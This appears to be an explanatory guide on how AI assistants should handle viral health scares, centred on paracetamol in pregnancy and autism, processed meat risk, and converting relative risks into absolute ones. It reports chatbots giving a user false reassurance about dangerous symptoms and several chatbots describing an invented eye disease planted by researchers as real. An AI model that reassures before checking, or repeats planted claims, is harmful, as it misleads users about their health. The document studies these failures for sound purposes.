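# How an AI assistant should answer questions about viral health scares

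## What a viral health scare is and what an answer has to get right

A viral health scare happens when a claim that a product, substance or activity is dangerous spreads faster than anyone checks the evidence. The claim may be true. Some scares start from a real recall or a sound study and others from a misread abstract, and the two kinds can look much the same for the first day or two. Many people now ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude about these claims, and the reply may be the only assessment they read.

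Suppose a user types: "Everyone's saying the preservative in my sliced bread doubles your risk of stomach cancer. I've eaten it every day for ten years, should I be worried?" (The preservative and its numbers are invented.) One bad answer would be, "A doubling of cancer risk is serious. Stop eating the bread today and ask your doctor about screening." Another would be, "Social media is full of food scares. Regulators approve preservatives before they reach the shops, so you have nothing to worry about."

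The alarming answer says the risk doubles without giving the baseline risk. The dismissive answer is about food scares in general and would be the same even if the preservative really were poisoning people, so if it is right about the bread, it is right only by luck. An answer is a false alarm if it leaves the user believing a risk is larger than the evidence supports, and a false reassurance if it leaves them believing the risk is smaller than the evidence supports.

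Either mistake can put people in hospital. Some American communities refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of the false belief that it causes autism, and this contributed to a measles outbreak across several states in 2025. *From emergence to amplification* (Sheppard, Durnell and Haufler, 2026) reports on 54 hospital patients in West Texas whose records were available. All of them were unvaccinated or of unknown vaccination status, and two died. An assistant that repeats such a claim adds to the same harm, even though no chatbot started this scare.

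SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) describes a lawsuit over false reassurance. Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT called his dizziness and blood pressure swings "not something dangerous" and told him he would need eight to ten more episodes before they warranted serious concern. According to the complaint, he put off treatment for about six weeks and then nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lung. He had asked about symptoms rather than a health scare, but the alleged failure is the same as in the second bread answer, which also gave reassurance before anyone had checked.

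### Three kinds of scare

In some scares, the claim is that people who use a product get a disease more often than people who don't. One example is the White House's 2025 warning about paracetamol in pregnancy and autism, after which orders of the drug fell. The assistant has to find the study, check whether the subjects were people or mice, and consider whether confounding could explain the result, meaning that a third factor connected with both the exposure and the disease produces the link. It also needs to know how common the disease is to begin with. If the harm is real, it usually builds up over years, so the user has time to think.

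Other scares concern a contaminant or additive in a product, such as lead in a spice. Nobody disputes that lead is toxic, so the answer should focus on the user's dose, which depends on how much lead the product contains and how much of the product the user eats. It should compare that dose with a reference dose. This is a daily intake that a regulator judges unlikely to cause harm over a lifetime, set with a safety margin. The amount of lead can vary greatly by brand and batch, and a recall notice can sometimes settle the question quickly.

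A third kind of scare involves an act that can cause immediate injury, such as the online challenge that led to a number of poisonings with the antihistamine diphenhydramine. Lifetime averages are nearly useless here. The assistant needs to know what a single attempt can do, how quickly it can do it, and, most importantly, whether someone has already tried it.

Some questions fit more than one category. The bread scare is about a statistical link, but it also involves an additive, so a full answer may need both the disease figures and the dose. Categorizing a question still helps the assistant decide what to look up first.

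### Hazard, risk and the calibrated user

A hazard is something that can cause harm at some dose or in some circumstances. A bottle of caustic drain cleaner is a hazard even in a locked cupboard. Risk is the chance that a particular harm will happen to particular people over a set period, at their actual exposure. If 10,000 households keep a bottle of the cleaner and two of them have an accident with it in a year, a household's risk of an accident is 2 in 10,000 per year. In many scares, readers mistake a true statement about a hazard for a statement about risk.

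Baseline risk is the chance of the harm without the exposure. Suppose 1 in 100 people who never eat the bread get stomach cancer in their lifetime. Absolute risk is the chance of the harm itself, which might be 2 in 100 among people who eat the bread daily. Relative risk is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, in this case 2. The risk difference is the risk with the exposure minus the risk without it, in this case 1 in 100. "Doubles your risk" gives only the relative risk, and would be just as accurate for a disease whose risk went from 1 in a million to 2 in a million.

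Journalists do not always have the base rate. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of press releases from medical journals, in which only 55% of the releases comparing two groups gave the base rates. So an assistant that only restates the coverage will often have no base rate to give.

A calibrated user's estimate of a risk, and their confidence in it, match the best available evidence. If the evidence on the bread is one weak study, a calibrated user might think "perhaps one extra case in a hundred, and quite possibly none." Treating one in a hundred as settled fact is bad calibration even though the number is right. A user who held the figure loosely was well calibrated even if a better study later overturns it.

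An answer has to leave the user with a correct belief, which is harder than producing correct text. The editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes a trial in which chatbots working alone diagnosed 95% of medical scenarios correctly. Members of the public who used the chatbots on the same scenarios identified the condition in only 35% of cases. The chatbots could evidently make the right diagnosis, but users usually did not learn it from them. Stronger models may narrow that gap, but a higher score for a model working alone would not show that the gap had narrowed.

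Calibration about one risk also differs from discernment, which is how well a person tells real dangers from unfounded ones. An assistant could make its users calmer about everything, including both unfounded fears about bread and real dangers such as lead. Users with unfounded fears would be better off, but they would be no better at telling which dangers are real.

### Why scares outrun the evidence

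Part of the reason is that anyone can film a warning in a few minutes, while checking it takes longer. Sheppard and colleagues note that misinformation often goes undetected for 10 to 20 hours after publication, so a user who asks on the first evening may be asking before any fact-checker has noticed the claim. The posts also offer little to check. Haß and Seifert (2025), in *Pharmacological topics of interest for young people*, examined 121 of the most-liked TikTok videos on drugs and hormones and found that 95 gave no source. They judged that 32% contained misinformation, but that figure depends partly on judgments that can be disputed. For example, they counted as false a doctor's remark that benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) with alcohol make one of the most dangerous drug interactions, because many other combinations can also kill, which seems harsh. For an assistant, it is more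 useful to know that several of the false claims were reassuring, such as that cannabis has no bearing on lung cancer or that CBD oil has no side effects. An assistant that debunks only alarming claims would miss these.

Psychology also helps explain why health scares alarm people. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed surveys in which people rated dozens of technologies and activities on qualities such as how voluntary, deadly and well understood they were. The ratings fell mostly along two dimensions. The first, dread, covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or unfairly distributed. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, that people cannot observe, or whose harm is delayed. Both raise perceived risk, but dread raises it more. Experts' ratings instead followed expected yearly deaths. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group,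 ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items, while experts ranked it twentieth. Experts were more concerned than League members about X-rays. A preservative with an unpronounceable name, which a company adds to bread and which might cause cancer decades later, scores high on both dimensions even before anyone has counted any cases.

Slovic saw some sense in the public's view of risk, since people care whether they chose a risk and who profits from it, and a death count leaves those things out. Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, made a related point with the formula "risk equals hazard plus outrage." Hazard is the technical size of the danger, roughly what epidemiologists call risk, and outrage is everything else that upsets people, such as a company that kept quiet or an authority that will not answer questions. The formula is more of a slogan than a measurement,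 since the two terms have no common unit, but it does explain why figures alone so often fail to calm people. A parent who learns that a manufacturer concealed a contaminated batch has a real grievance even if the dose was trivial, and an assistant can acknowledge that grievance without exaggerating the dose.

The evidence that news coverage distorts people's sense of risk is more mixed than is commonly assumed. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and others asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. People overestimated dramatic causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimated less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. Press coverage was skewed the same way. A 1997 analysis of print media, cited by Farmer and colleagues, found that tobacco received 23% of the space its share of deaths would warrant, while illicit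 drugs received 1,740%, or about 75 times as much space per death.

Farmer and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean, rather than the coverage, could explain the misjudgement. When people are unsure of a number, their guesses drift towards the middle of the range, so they guess too high for rare causes and too low for common ones even if they have seen no news coverage. Since many dramatic causes are rare, the result looks like media influence. But the 1978 study also found that people gave different estimates for causes with similar death tolls. Regression does not readily explain this, so coverage may still be part of the explanation. More recent work that Farmer and colleagues cite suggests that the public resists at least some kinds of media emphasis better than researchers used to assume. An assistant therefore has little reason to presume that a worried user has believed an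 exaggeration.

### How many people ask, and what an answer can do that a headline cannot

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026) reports that more than 300 million people bring health-related questions to ChatGPT each week. In January the figure was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they vary with the definition used. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), also from January, reports that one in four of just over 800 million regular users ask about healthcare each week, or a little over 200 million people.

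Independent US figures are consistent with this. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* used 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations, shared by tens of thousands of volunteers and covering a year. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten, and its share peaked at about one in eight around five and six in the morning, when few doctors' offices are open. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 34% use chatbots for health, rising to 44% among those under 30. Of all those who use chatbots for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful.

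It is much less clear how many of these questions concern a scare. The survey offered eight reasons for using a chatbot, none of which was checking a claim from the news or social media. The closest figure comes from *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), which found that only 5 of 214 people had used an AI tool to cross-check what they had read on health websites or through search engines. The paper appeared in March 2025, and the practice has probably become more common since.

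A headline reaches more people than any single answer, but everyone reads the same headline. An assistant replies to one user about the bread that user has eaten for ten years, so the reply reads as a verdict on their own case. Since July, users in the United States have been able to let ChatGPT draw on their medical records, which makes its answers more personal. Answers also tend to arrive when someone is about to act. 15% of American adults told Kikuchi and colleagues that they use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. Users can also press for more, and over several weeks a mistaken answer can become a settled view, as Winters alleges happened to him. An assistant writes just as fluently when it is guessing as when it is drawing on a large trial.

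There is some evidence on the other side. Among the 63 chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's sample, 48% had followed the advice and only 19% had cross-checked it, both lower shares than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. People seemed somewhat warier of chatbots yet less likely to catch their mistakes, though the sample is small. OpenAI's head of health products, Ashley Alexander, told reporters who asked about the lawsuit that treating chatbots as the full explanation for medical decisions oversimplifies those decisions. That is fair, and it is a reason to say only that an answer *may* matter more than a headline.

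### The order of the work

If anyone may already have swallowed, inhaled or attempted something dangerous, the assistant should give emergency advice first. Otherwise, it should start by establishing what people are alleging, where the claim started, and whether the evidence supports it. Next, it should estimate the risk, by converting a relative risk into an absolute one or comparing a dose with a safety limit. If it does the arithmetic before checking the claim, it may produce a precise figure from a study that does not exist. It should choose its tone after estimating the risk, because a tone chosen earlier, whether grave or breezy, tends to bias the estimate. Advice comes last because it depends on the size of the risk, how certain the estimate is, and the downsides of the precaution.

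For the sliced bread, the assistant might answer: "The claim comes from one study that asked people what they remembered eating, so it can't show that the preservative causes cancer. If it does, about 2 in 100 people who eat this bread every day would get stomach cancer over a lifetime, instead of 1 in 100. You don't need screening because of this, and if it bothers you, you can easily switch to a loaf without the preservative."

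## Finding out what is claimed and whether the evidence supports it

A claim such as "Tylenol causes autism" is too loose to check. An assistant should first restate it as an exposure, a harm, a population and a time. Here the question becomes whether children whose mothers took paracetamol during pregnancy are more likely to have an autism diagnosis by age ten, say, than if their mothers had not taken it. (Americans call the drug acetaminophen, and Tylenol is its best-known brand.)

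Restating a claim often shows that people are arguing about different things. They may have different exposures in mind, and research on women who took tablets daily for five months may have little bearing on a woman who took two for a fever. Studies also measure harm differently. Some researchers count autism diagnoses, while others score toddlers on a questionnaire about traits, and a high score at 18 months is not a diagnosis. If the user's message doesn't make clear which version of the claim they mean, the assistant can answer the most likely one and say which it is.

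### Tracing and dating the claim

A user who asks about Tylenol has probably seen a clip of the 22 September 2025 press conference at which President Trump told pregnant women not to take it. The White House's *FACT* (2025), a web page from the same day, lists the research behind the warning, and an assistant can use it to find the studies. CIDRAP, a health news service at the University of Minnesota, says in *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn't increase risk of child's autism or ADHD* that the president had no new evidence.

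Some items on the list also repeat the same evidence. One bullet point cites the Boston Birth Cohort, and another cites a Johns Hopkins press release about the same cohort. The Harvard and Mount Sinai links both lead to announcements of a single review, and the page's quotation from Andrea Baccarelli, the dean of Harvard's public health school, is also about that review. An assistant should count separate sets of data, because the same study can easily appear several times.

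How much the assistant can conclude depends on the kind of study behind the claim. In a trial, researchers assign people to the exposure at random, so the groups differ in other ways only by chance. In a cohort study, researchers follow people with and without the exposure and compare what happens to them, which can establish a link but often doesn't explain it. Nobody seems to have run a trial on paracetamol and autism. Oliveira, Lemos and colleagues (2026), in *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, looked for both trials and cohort studies, and all eight studies they included were observational.

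An animal study can show that a substance is a hazard, though perhaps only at doses far above what people take. A case report describes one or a few patients. It provides almost no evidence that something taken during pregnancy causes autism, since some children will have autism whatever their mothers took, but it can be enough to establish a quick and distinctive harm, such as a seizure an hour after an overdose. Sometimes the posts cite only each other and lead to no original source.

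The assistant also has to search for anything newer than its training data. Training data ending in late 2025 could include the White House warning, but not the three large cohort studies from 2026, from Taiwan, Denmark and Hong Kong, or that year's guidance from the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, an American body of specialists in high-risk pregnancy. The Highland County Press' *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy* reports that the society still recommends the drug as the first choice for pain and fever.

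A recently published review can still omit recent studies. Oliveira and colleagues published theirs in May 2026 but had stopped searching in October 2025, so it includes none of those three cohorts. In September 2026, Amorim, Delgado and colleagues disputed the review's main result in *Comments on: Prenatal acetaminophen and autism*. An assistant that finds a striking study should therefore search for its title with words such as "comment", "correction" and "retraction". If nothing turns up, the assistant should say that nobody seems to have checked the claim yet.

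### A disease with a single source

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania. Computer screens supposedly caused it, and its symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how the team planted it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers scientists post online before anyone has reviewed them.

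The team left plenty of clues that the work was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." According to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, the funders included the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these replies went to people who had asked only about discoloured eyelids. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported the replies in *Nature*. These individual examples don't show how often chatbots made the mistake, and the models are long out of date. An assistant that searches today will find a Wikipedia page about the hoax, but it won't find one for a newly invented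 scare.

Everything a model could learn or look up about bixonimania came from one team, whereas a false paper about asthma would appear among many thousands of sound ones. The four texts agreed because the same people had written them. Other scientists then cited the preprints, evidently without reading them, and each citation looked like another source. Even careful researchers sometimes rely on papers they have not read in full. Oliveira and colleagues included an Italian study of 153 people without obtaining its full text, though they disclosed this and checked that leaving it out changed little.

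The best defence is to check who has seen a patient. A real eye disease should eventually turn up in clinics unconnected with the people who first described it. If every page leads back to one team, the assistant could answer, "Every description I can find goes back to two unreviewed papers by the same group, and I can't find any other doctor who has reported a case." That answer would be fair whether the disease was a hoax or real but newly described.

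### How a link can arise without a cause

There is plenty of data on paracetamol, and many studies find slightly more autism among children whose mothers took it during pregnancy, but people disagree about why.

Pregnant women usually take paracetamol because something is wrong, such as a fever, an infection or a migraine, and that problem might affect the child. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Researchers who work from medical records often cannot separate the effects of a fever from those of the drug taken to lower it (Fortune, 2025).

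An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose paracetamol has no effect on autism. Of 10,000 pregnant women, 2,000 have a high fever, and 3% of their children have autism, compared with 2% of the other women's children. Of the women with a fever, 80% take paracetamol, while only 20% of the others do. Of the 3,200 women who take the drug, 80 have a child with autism, or 2.5%. Of the 6,800 who don't, 140 do, or about 2.1%. The drug appears to raise the risk by about a fifth. The difference disappears if researchers compare feverish women only with other feverish women, but they can do this only if somebody recorded the fevers.

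Genes can have the same effect. Oliveira and colleagues cite a British study of women's genetic scores for ADHD, which combine many small inherited influences on the condition. A woman's odds of taking paracetamol late in pregnancy were 11% higher for each standard deviation increase in her score. She also passes some of those genes to her child, so taking paracetamol and a later diagnosis in the child can be correlated even if neither causes the other.

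Researchers can rule out many other explanations for a link between paracetamol in pregnancy and autism by comparing siblings. They find mothers who took paracetamol in one pregnancy but not in another, and check whether the exposed child is more likely to have autism than the unexposed one. The children have the same mother and usually the same father and home, so whatever the family shares cannot explain a difference between them. Siblings inherit different genes, but they do so by chance, so those differences should not be related to which child was exposed.

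Comparing siblings doesn't control for things that change between pregnancies, such as a fever the mother had in only one of them. If fever raises the chance of autism, this flaw would make paracetamol look worse than it is, so a sibling study that still finds no difference is even more reassuring.

Some other common tests of causation help less than they seem to. One is whether heavier use is associated with more harm. In a Danish cohort from 2016 that Oliveira and colleagues include, use for more than 20 weeks was associated with nearly double the risk of autism combined with hyperactivity. But a woman who needs a painkiller for 20 weeks is probably quite ill, so heavier use can reflect worse illness. Another test is whether there is a plausible mechanism, but plausible mechanisms are easy to find. Paracetamol crosses the placenta and might deplete an antioxidant that protects brain cells.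 That is a good reason to run a study, but the assistant can infer little from it about what the study will find.

### What the paracetamol studies found

In the largest study, *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism, ADHD, and Intellectual Disability* (*JAMA*, 2024), Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues followed 2,480,797 children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019. About 186,000 of them had mothers with recorded paracetamol (acetaminophen) use during pregnancy. By age ten, 1.53% of the exposed children had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of the others.

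The researchers then adjusted for differences between the mothers and calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly diagnoses accumulate in two groups. For a condition this uncommon, it means much the same as a relative risk. The hazard ratio was 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.02 to 1.08. That corresponds to a difference of 0.09 percentage points at age ten. When the researchers compared siblings, the small link disappeared: the hazard ratio was 0.98, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.04.

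An assistant should take such figures from the original paper. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* (Ben Saad, Barki and colleagues, 2026) calls this study the best evidence available but misreports two of its results. It gives the autism rate among exposed children as 1.42%, apparently by adding the adjusted difference to the unadjusted rate in the other group. It also gives the sibling hazard ratio for ADHD as 1.03 instead of the 0.98 that the study found. Neither error changes the conclusion, but an assistant that repeated them would misstate the study's results.

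epocrates' *Another study challenges autism, ADHD concerns tied to prenatal acetaminophen* (2026) summarises a Hong Kong study by Luo and colleagues, with 124,333 children in the autism analysis. Here too the ordinary comparison showed a link, and here too it disappeared between siblings, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 and an interval of 0.91 to 1.11. The team also ran what epidemiologists call a negative control, which means testing an exposure that cannot have caused the harm. The body clears paracetamol within about a day, so tablets from before a pregnancy cannot reach the fetus. Yet women who had used the drug before pregnancy also had more children with autism, with a hazard ratio of 1.12. Something about the women or their families must account for that link, and it could equally account for the one during pregnancy.

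Press offices can overstate reassuring findings as well as alarming ones. The University of Hong Kong announced that the drug "does not increase the risk" of autism, which is slightly too strong because the confidence interval includes an increase of about 10%.

The Danish study, by Prahm and colleagues, shows why raw rates can mislead in either direction. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children* reports that 1.8% of exposed children had an autism diagnosis, compared with 3.0% of the others. One likely reason is that doctors prescribed more paracetamol in recent years, so the exposed children were younger and had had less time to get a diagnosis. The lower rate doesn't show that paracetamol prevents autism. After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 1.03 (interval 0.95 to 1.12), and between siblings it was 1.09 (0.91 to 1.27). Prahm and colleagues consider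 an increase above 12% unlikely, but that limit comes from the whole-population comparison, and the sibling comparison alone would allow a larger increase.

A more serious weakness of the Danish study is that it counts only prescriptions. Only 2.1% of the children's mothers had filled one, while Oliveira and colleagues put use in pregnancy at over 50%, so many of the "unexposed" mothers must have bought the drug at a pharmacy or supermarket. If paracetamol raised the risk by 20% and half of the comparison group had taken it, that group's risk would be 10% too high, and the study would show an increase of only about 9%. Including 1.5 million children makes the result precise but does not correct this dilution.

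Critics make a similar point about Sweden, where the records show use in about 7.5% of pregnancies. The article *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Uncertain Evidence, Certain Consequences* (2026) discusses this objection and adds another, that comparing siblings could remove part of a real effect if the drug did harm through something siblings share, such as a family tendency to oxidative stress.

epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026) describes a Taiwanese cohort of two million births in which the link again disappeared when siblings were compared. But the results changed when the researchers separated families by which child had been exposed. When only the older child had been exposed, exposure was associated with a 75% higher risk of autism. When only the younger had been, it was associated with a 26% lower risk. Paracetamol is very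 unlikely to cause autism in older siblings and prevent it in younger ones. In both groups the older child was diagnosed more often, which suggests that something related to birth order or timing distorted the comparison. The researchers called their results inconclusive at best, according to Scimex's *Is there a link between paracetamol during pregnancy and autism and ADHD*, and that seems right. Comparing siblings is therefore not enough to settle the question.

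Some reviews still find a link. Oliveira and colleagues pooled their eight studies and found 18% higher odds of an autism diagnosis, but acknowledged that family factors might be responsible. Amorim and colleagues object that this result comes from a single estimate that the reviewers copied incorrectly. There is good reason to suspect an error. When Oliveira and colleagues combined diagnoses with symptoms, they again got an odds ratio of 1.18, with an interval of 1.15 to 1.21. Only the Swedish cohort, with about 97% of the people in the pool, is large enough to produce such a narrow interval, but its adjusted hazard ratio was 1.05, well below that range. The reviewers seem to have used some other Swedish number, perhaps an unadjusted one.

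The highest figures come from the Boston cohort, whose researchers measured the drug in blood from the umbilical cord. Children whose levels were in the top third had 3.6 times the odds of an autism diagnosis. Measuring the drug avoids relying on mothers' memories, but because the body clears it quickly, cord blood mostly shows what a woman took around the time of birth. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Reassurance Amidst Uncertainty* (2026) adds that studies of this type are small, may have unrepresentative participants, and have results that do not match those of the large cohorts.

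A review from October 2026 reached a similar conclusion to the sibling studies. Dolan (2026), in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link*, reports that the apparent risks shrank when the reviewers kept to the best research, though small associations remained in some analyses. On the evidence as of December 2026, paracetamol in pregnancy probably does not cause autism. A relative increase in risk of a few per cent is hard to rule out, and there is less evidence about women who take it for months than about those who take it occasionally.

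### When official bodies disagree

In September 2025 the American government gave several different accounts of this evidence. Trump repeated "Don't take Tylenol" and spoke of a "very increased" risk, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA to tweak Tylenol safety label, relabel decades-old GSK drug*. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Against Tylenol Use, Citing Unproven Link to Autism* (2025) reports that at the same event he gave women the much milder advice to limit it "unless medically necessary". The White House claimed on its page that the drug "may cause long-term neurological effects" and left out the Swedish study.

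The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, began changing the drug's label that day, but wrote that "a causal relationship has not been established and there are contrary studies". It also noted that no other over-the-counter drug is approved to treat fever in pregnancy, and that aspirin and ibuprofen can harm the fetus. According to press reports relayed by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, FDA commissioner Marty Makary nevertheless told Fox News that there was overwhelming evidence of causation.

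Other organizations agreed with the more cautious text or went further. Ben Saad and colleagues quote the European Medicines Agency, which saw no new evidence that justified changing its advice, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, which called the drug safe. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine was more reserved, calling the evidence for causation "simply inconclusive".

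The warning still had an effect. A *Lancet* study from March 2026 found that emergency department orders of paracetamol for pregnant patients fell by 10% after the announcement and then recovered. These orders do not show what women took at home, or whether anyone left a fever untreated. Untreated fever in pregnancy, especially in the first three months, raises the risk of miscarriage and premature birth.

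An assistant has serious reasons to simply pass on official advice. Regulators employ specialists and can demand data from manufacturers that outsiders never see. They are also accountable for their mistakes, whereas a chatbot can misread a table and repeat the error to many people before anyone notices. When an agency recalls a contaminated spice, it has the laboratory results and the assistant does not, so the assistant should nearly always defer to the agency.

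Deference does not produce an answer about paracetamol, though, because the assistant would have to choose between the White House, the FDA's written notice and the FDA's commissioner. If it followed the user's government, a woman in Ohio and a woman in France could get opposite answers about the same drug. The American answer might also change after an election, without any new study.

The assistant can instead weigh the research directly, since the studies are public and the White House did not claim to have any others. The risk is that an assistant can pick studies to suit a conclusion as easily as a press office can.

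If the officials have unpublished evidence, such as test results, inspection reports or records of side effects, the assistant should give their warning a lot of weight, even when it cannot see that evidence. If they are interpreting papers that anyone can read, their view is one expert interpretation among several, and the assistant can check which papers they used and which they left out. The assistant should also consider what could happen if the user follows the warning. Throwing away a jar of spice is a very small loss, but avoiding the main fever drug used in pregnancy could do harm.

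Whatever the assistant concludes, it should mention the disagreement. The user has probably heard the president's remarks, and an answer that ignored them would seem ignorant or evasive. It is better to explain what each side relies on and which evidence is stronger than to give each side one sentence, which would lead the user to think the evidence is evenly split. It would also be wrong to say "All experts agree that it's safe", given the wording of the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine's 2025 statement.

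The assistant should also avoid commenting on motives. Ben Saad and colleagues call the controversy political rather than scientific. They may be right, but that doesn't affect whether the drug causes autism, and a user who trusts the president may well stop reading if the assistant repeats it.

The two sides' advice differs less than the headlines suggest. The White House cited a 2021 statement by 91 scientists. The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin for prescribers, criticises the statement because no professional organisation has endorsed it. But the scientists only ask women to take "the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time", and the European Medicines Agency gives almost the same advice.

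Suppose a woman writes that she took Tylenol for a fever at 14 weeks of pregnancy, has now seen the White House warning about autism and is afraid she has harmed her baby. An assistant could reply: "The Tylenol is very unlikely to cause autism in your baby. The White House based its warning on studies in which children were slightly more likely to have autism if their mothers took it during pregnancy. When researchers in Sweden and Hong Kong compared siblings, that difference disappeared, and the FDA itself wrote that nobody had shown that the drug causes autism. Researchers can't rule out a very small effect. A high fever can be risky in pregnancy, so it was reasonable to treat it, and if it comes back you should call your doctor or midwife."

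On the evening of the announcement, the reply should have been less confident, something like "probably not." The Swedish study was already available, as was a Japanese study of more than 200,000 children that found the same result, but the Hong Kong team had not yet shown that use before pregnancy was also associated with autism.

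## Turning a relative risk into an absolute one

In 1995 a British drug-safety committee warned that the newest contraceptive pills doubled the risk of life-threatening blood clots compared with the previous generation. The warning gave only this relative risk. *Communicating Relative Risk Changes with Baseline Risk* (Bodemer, Meder and Gigerenzer, 2014) reports that the absolute risk rose from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000.

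An assistant that has checked a claim and found a real study behind it can usually supply the missing figures with three lines of arithmetic:

- exposed risk = baseline risk × relative risk
- risk difference = exposed risk − baseline risk
- number needed to harm = 1 ÷ risk difference

The number needed to harm is how many people have to take the pill, or eat the food, for one of them to suffer a harm they would otherwise have avoided. For the 1995 pill, it was 7,000.

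Headlines usually give a percentage increase, which the assistant has to add to 1 before multiplying by the baseline risk. "18% higher" means a relative risk of 1.18, and "100% higher" means 2. "Three times the risk" means 3, but "300% higher" means 4.

### Processed meat and bowel cancer

In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency announced that each 50 grams of processed meat a person eats daily, about one hot dog, raises their risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. In Britain roughly 6 in 100 people get bowel cancer during their lives. Multiplying 6 by 1.18 gives 7.08, so an assistant could say, "If 100 people ate a hot dog every day, about 7 of them would get bowel cancer during their lives, instead of 6."

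The risk difference is just over 1 in 100, and the number needed to harm is 93. The inputs are too rough to support a figure that exact, so "about 100" is better.

The 18% increase is for eating 50 grams a day. For someone who averages 25 grams, the risk would rise by about 9%, from 6 in 100 to about 6.5. At 100 grams a day, it would be a little over 8 in 100, if the risk keeps rising in proportion to the amount.

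A number needed to harm is meaningful only if the exposure causes the harm. The cancer agency classes processed meat as a cause of cancer, so it makes sense to use one for processed meat. In the invented example of fever and paracetamol, the formula would give one extra case of autism for every 227 women who took the drug, even though the drug harmed nobody.

Even when the link is causal, the number needed to harm may not help the user much, because a smaller number means a larger danger. *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions* (Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, 2008) suggests that this reversal may mislead people about the equivalent figure for benefits, the number needed to treat. An assistant can check its arithmetic with the number needed to harm and give the user the risks with and without the exposure instead.

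### Choosing the baseline

The relative risk comes from the study, but the baseline risk should come from people like the user. The calculation assumes that an exposure multiplies everyone's risk by about the same amount. That assumption is often reasonable, since relative risks tend to vary less between groups of patients than absolute risks do.

The absolute risk depends most on the person's age and the period covered. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a 40-year-old has a 3 in 1,000 chance of bowel cancer over the next ten years and a 70-year-old has a 20 in 1,000 chance. An 18% relative increase raises the younger person's risk to about 3.5 in 1,000 and the older person's to about 23.6. Neither result conflicts with "6 in 100 rising to 7", which covers a whole lifetime. A user deciding whether to change their diet at 40 may want the lifetime figure, but the assistant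 has to say which period it is using, because a risk is nearly meaningless without one.

The baseline also has to be for the same harm as the relative risk. The Danish paracetamol study found nearly double the risk of autism combined with hyperactivity after more than 20 weeks of use. Doubling the rate of all autism diagnoses would give many more extra cases than the study supports.

National statistics also include people who already have the exposure. If half the population ate 50 grams of processed meat a day and the overall lifetime risk was 6 in 100, the risk would be about 5.5 in 100 for those who didn't and 6.5 in 100 for those who did. The difference is still about 1 in 100, so the correction is unnecessary for bacon. It matters a lot when an exposure is both strong and common. If a fifth of people do something that multiplies a risk by ten, the risk among everyone else is only about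 a third of the national average. An assistant that used the average as the baseline would make the danger look nearly three times as large as it is.

The study's own comparison group avoids this problem, and its figures cover the right harm and period. But the participants may be much older or sicker than the user. If the user has not given an age, the assistant can assume a typical one and say so ("for someone of about 50"), which also lets the user correct it.

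### Hazard ratios, odds ratios and intervals

Many studies report a hazard ratio or an odds ratio instead of a relative risk. The assistant can treat all three as the same when the harm is uncommon, say below 10 in 100, but not when it is common. With a baseline of 40 in 100, a relative risk of 2 gives exposed people a risk of 80 in 100, but a hazard ratio of 2 gives 64 in 100 and an odds ratio of 2 gives 57 in 100. If the hazard ratio (HR) stays constant over time, the exposed risk is 1 − (1 − baseline)^HR. For an odds ratio (OR), the exposed risk is (OR × baseline) / (1 − baseline + OR × baseline).

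The assistant converts a confidence interval to absolute terms by multiplying the baseline risk by each end of the interval. The Swedish comparison of siblings gave a hazard ratio for autism of 0.98, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.04. About 133 in 10,000 of the unexposed children in that study had a diagnosis by age ten. In absolute terms, the interval runs from about 9 fewer cases in 10,000 to about 5 more, which is probably easier for a pregnant woman to interpret than "0.93 to 1.04". A number needed to harm would make no sense here because the range of differences includes zero.

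The range accounts only for chance. It would be just as narrow if confounding had produced the whole link or the assistant had picked the wrong baseline.

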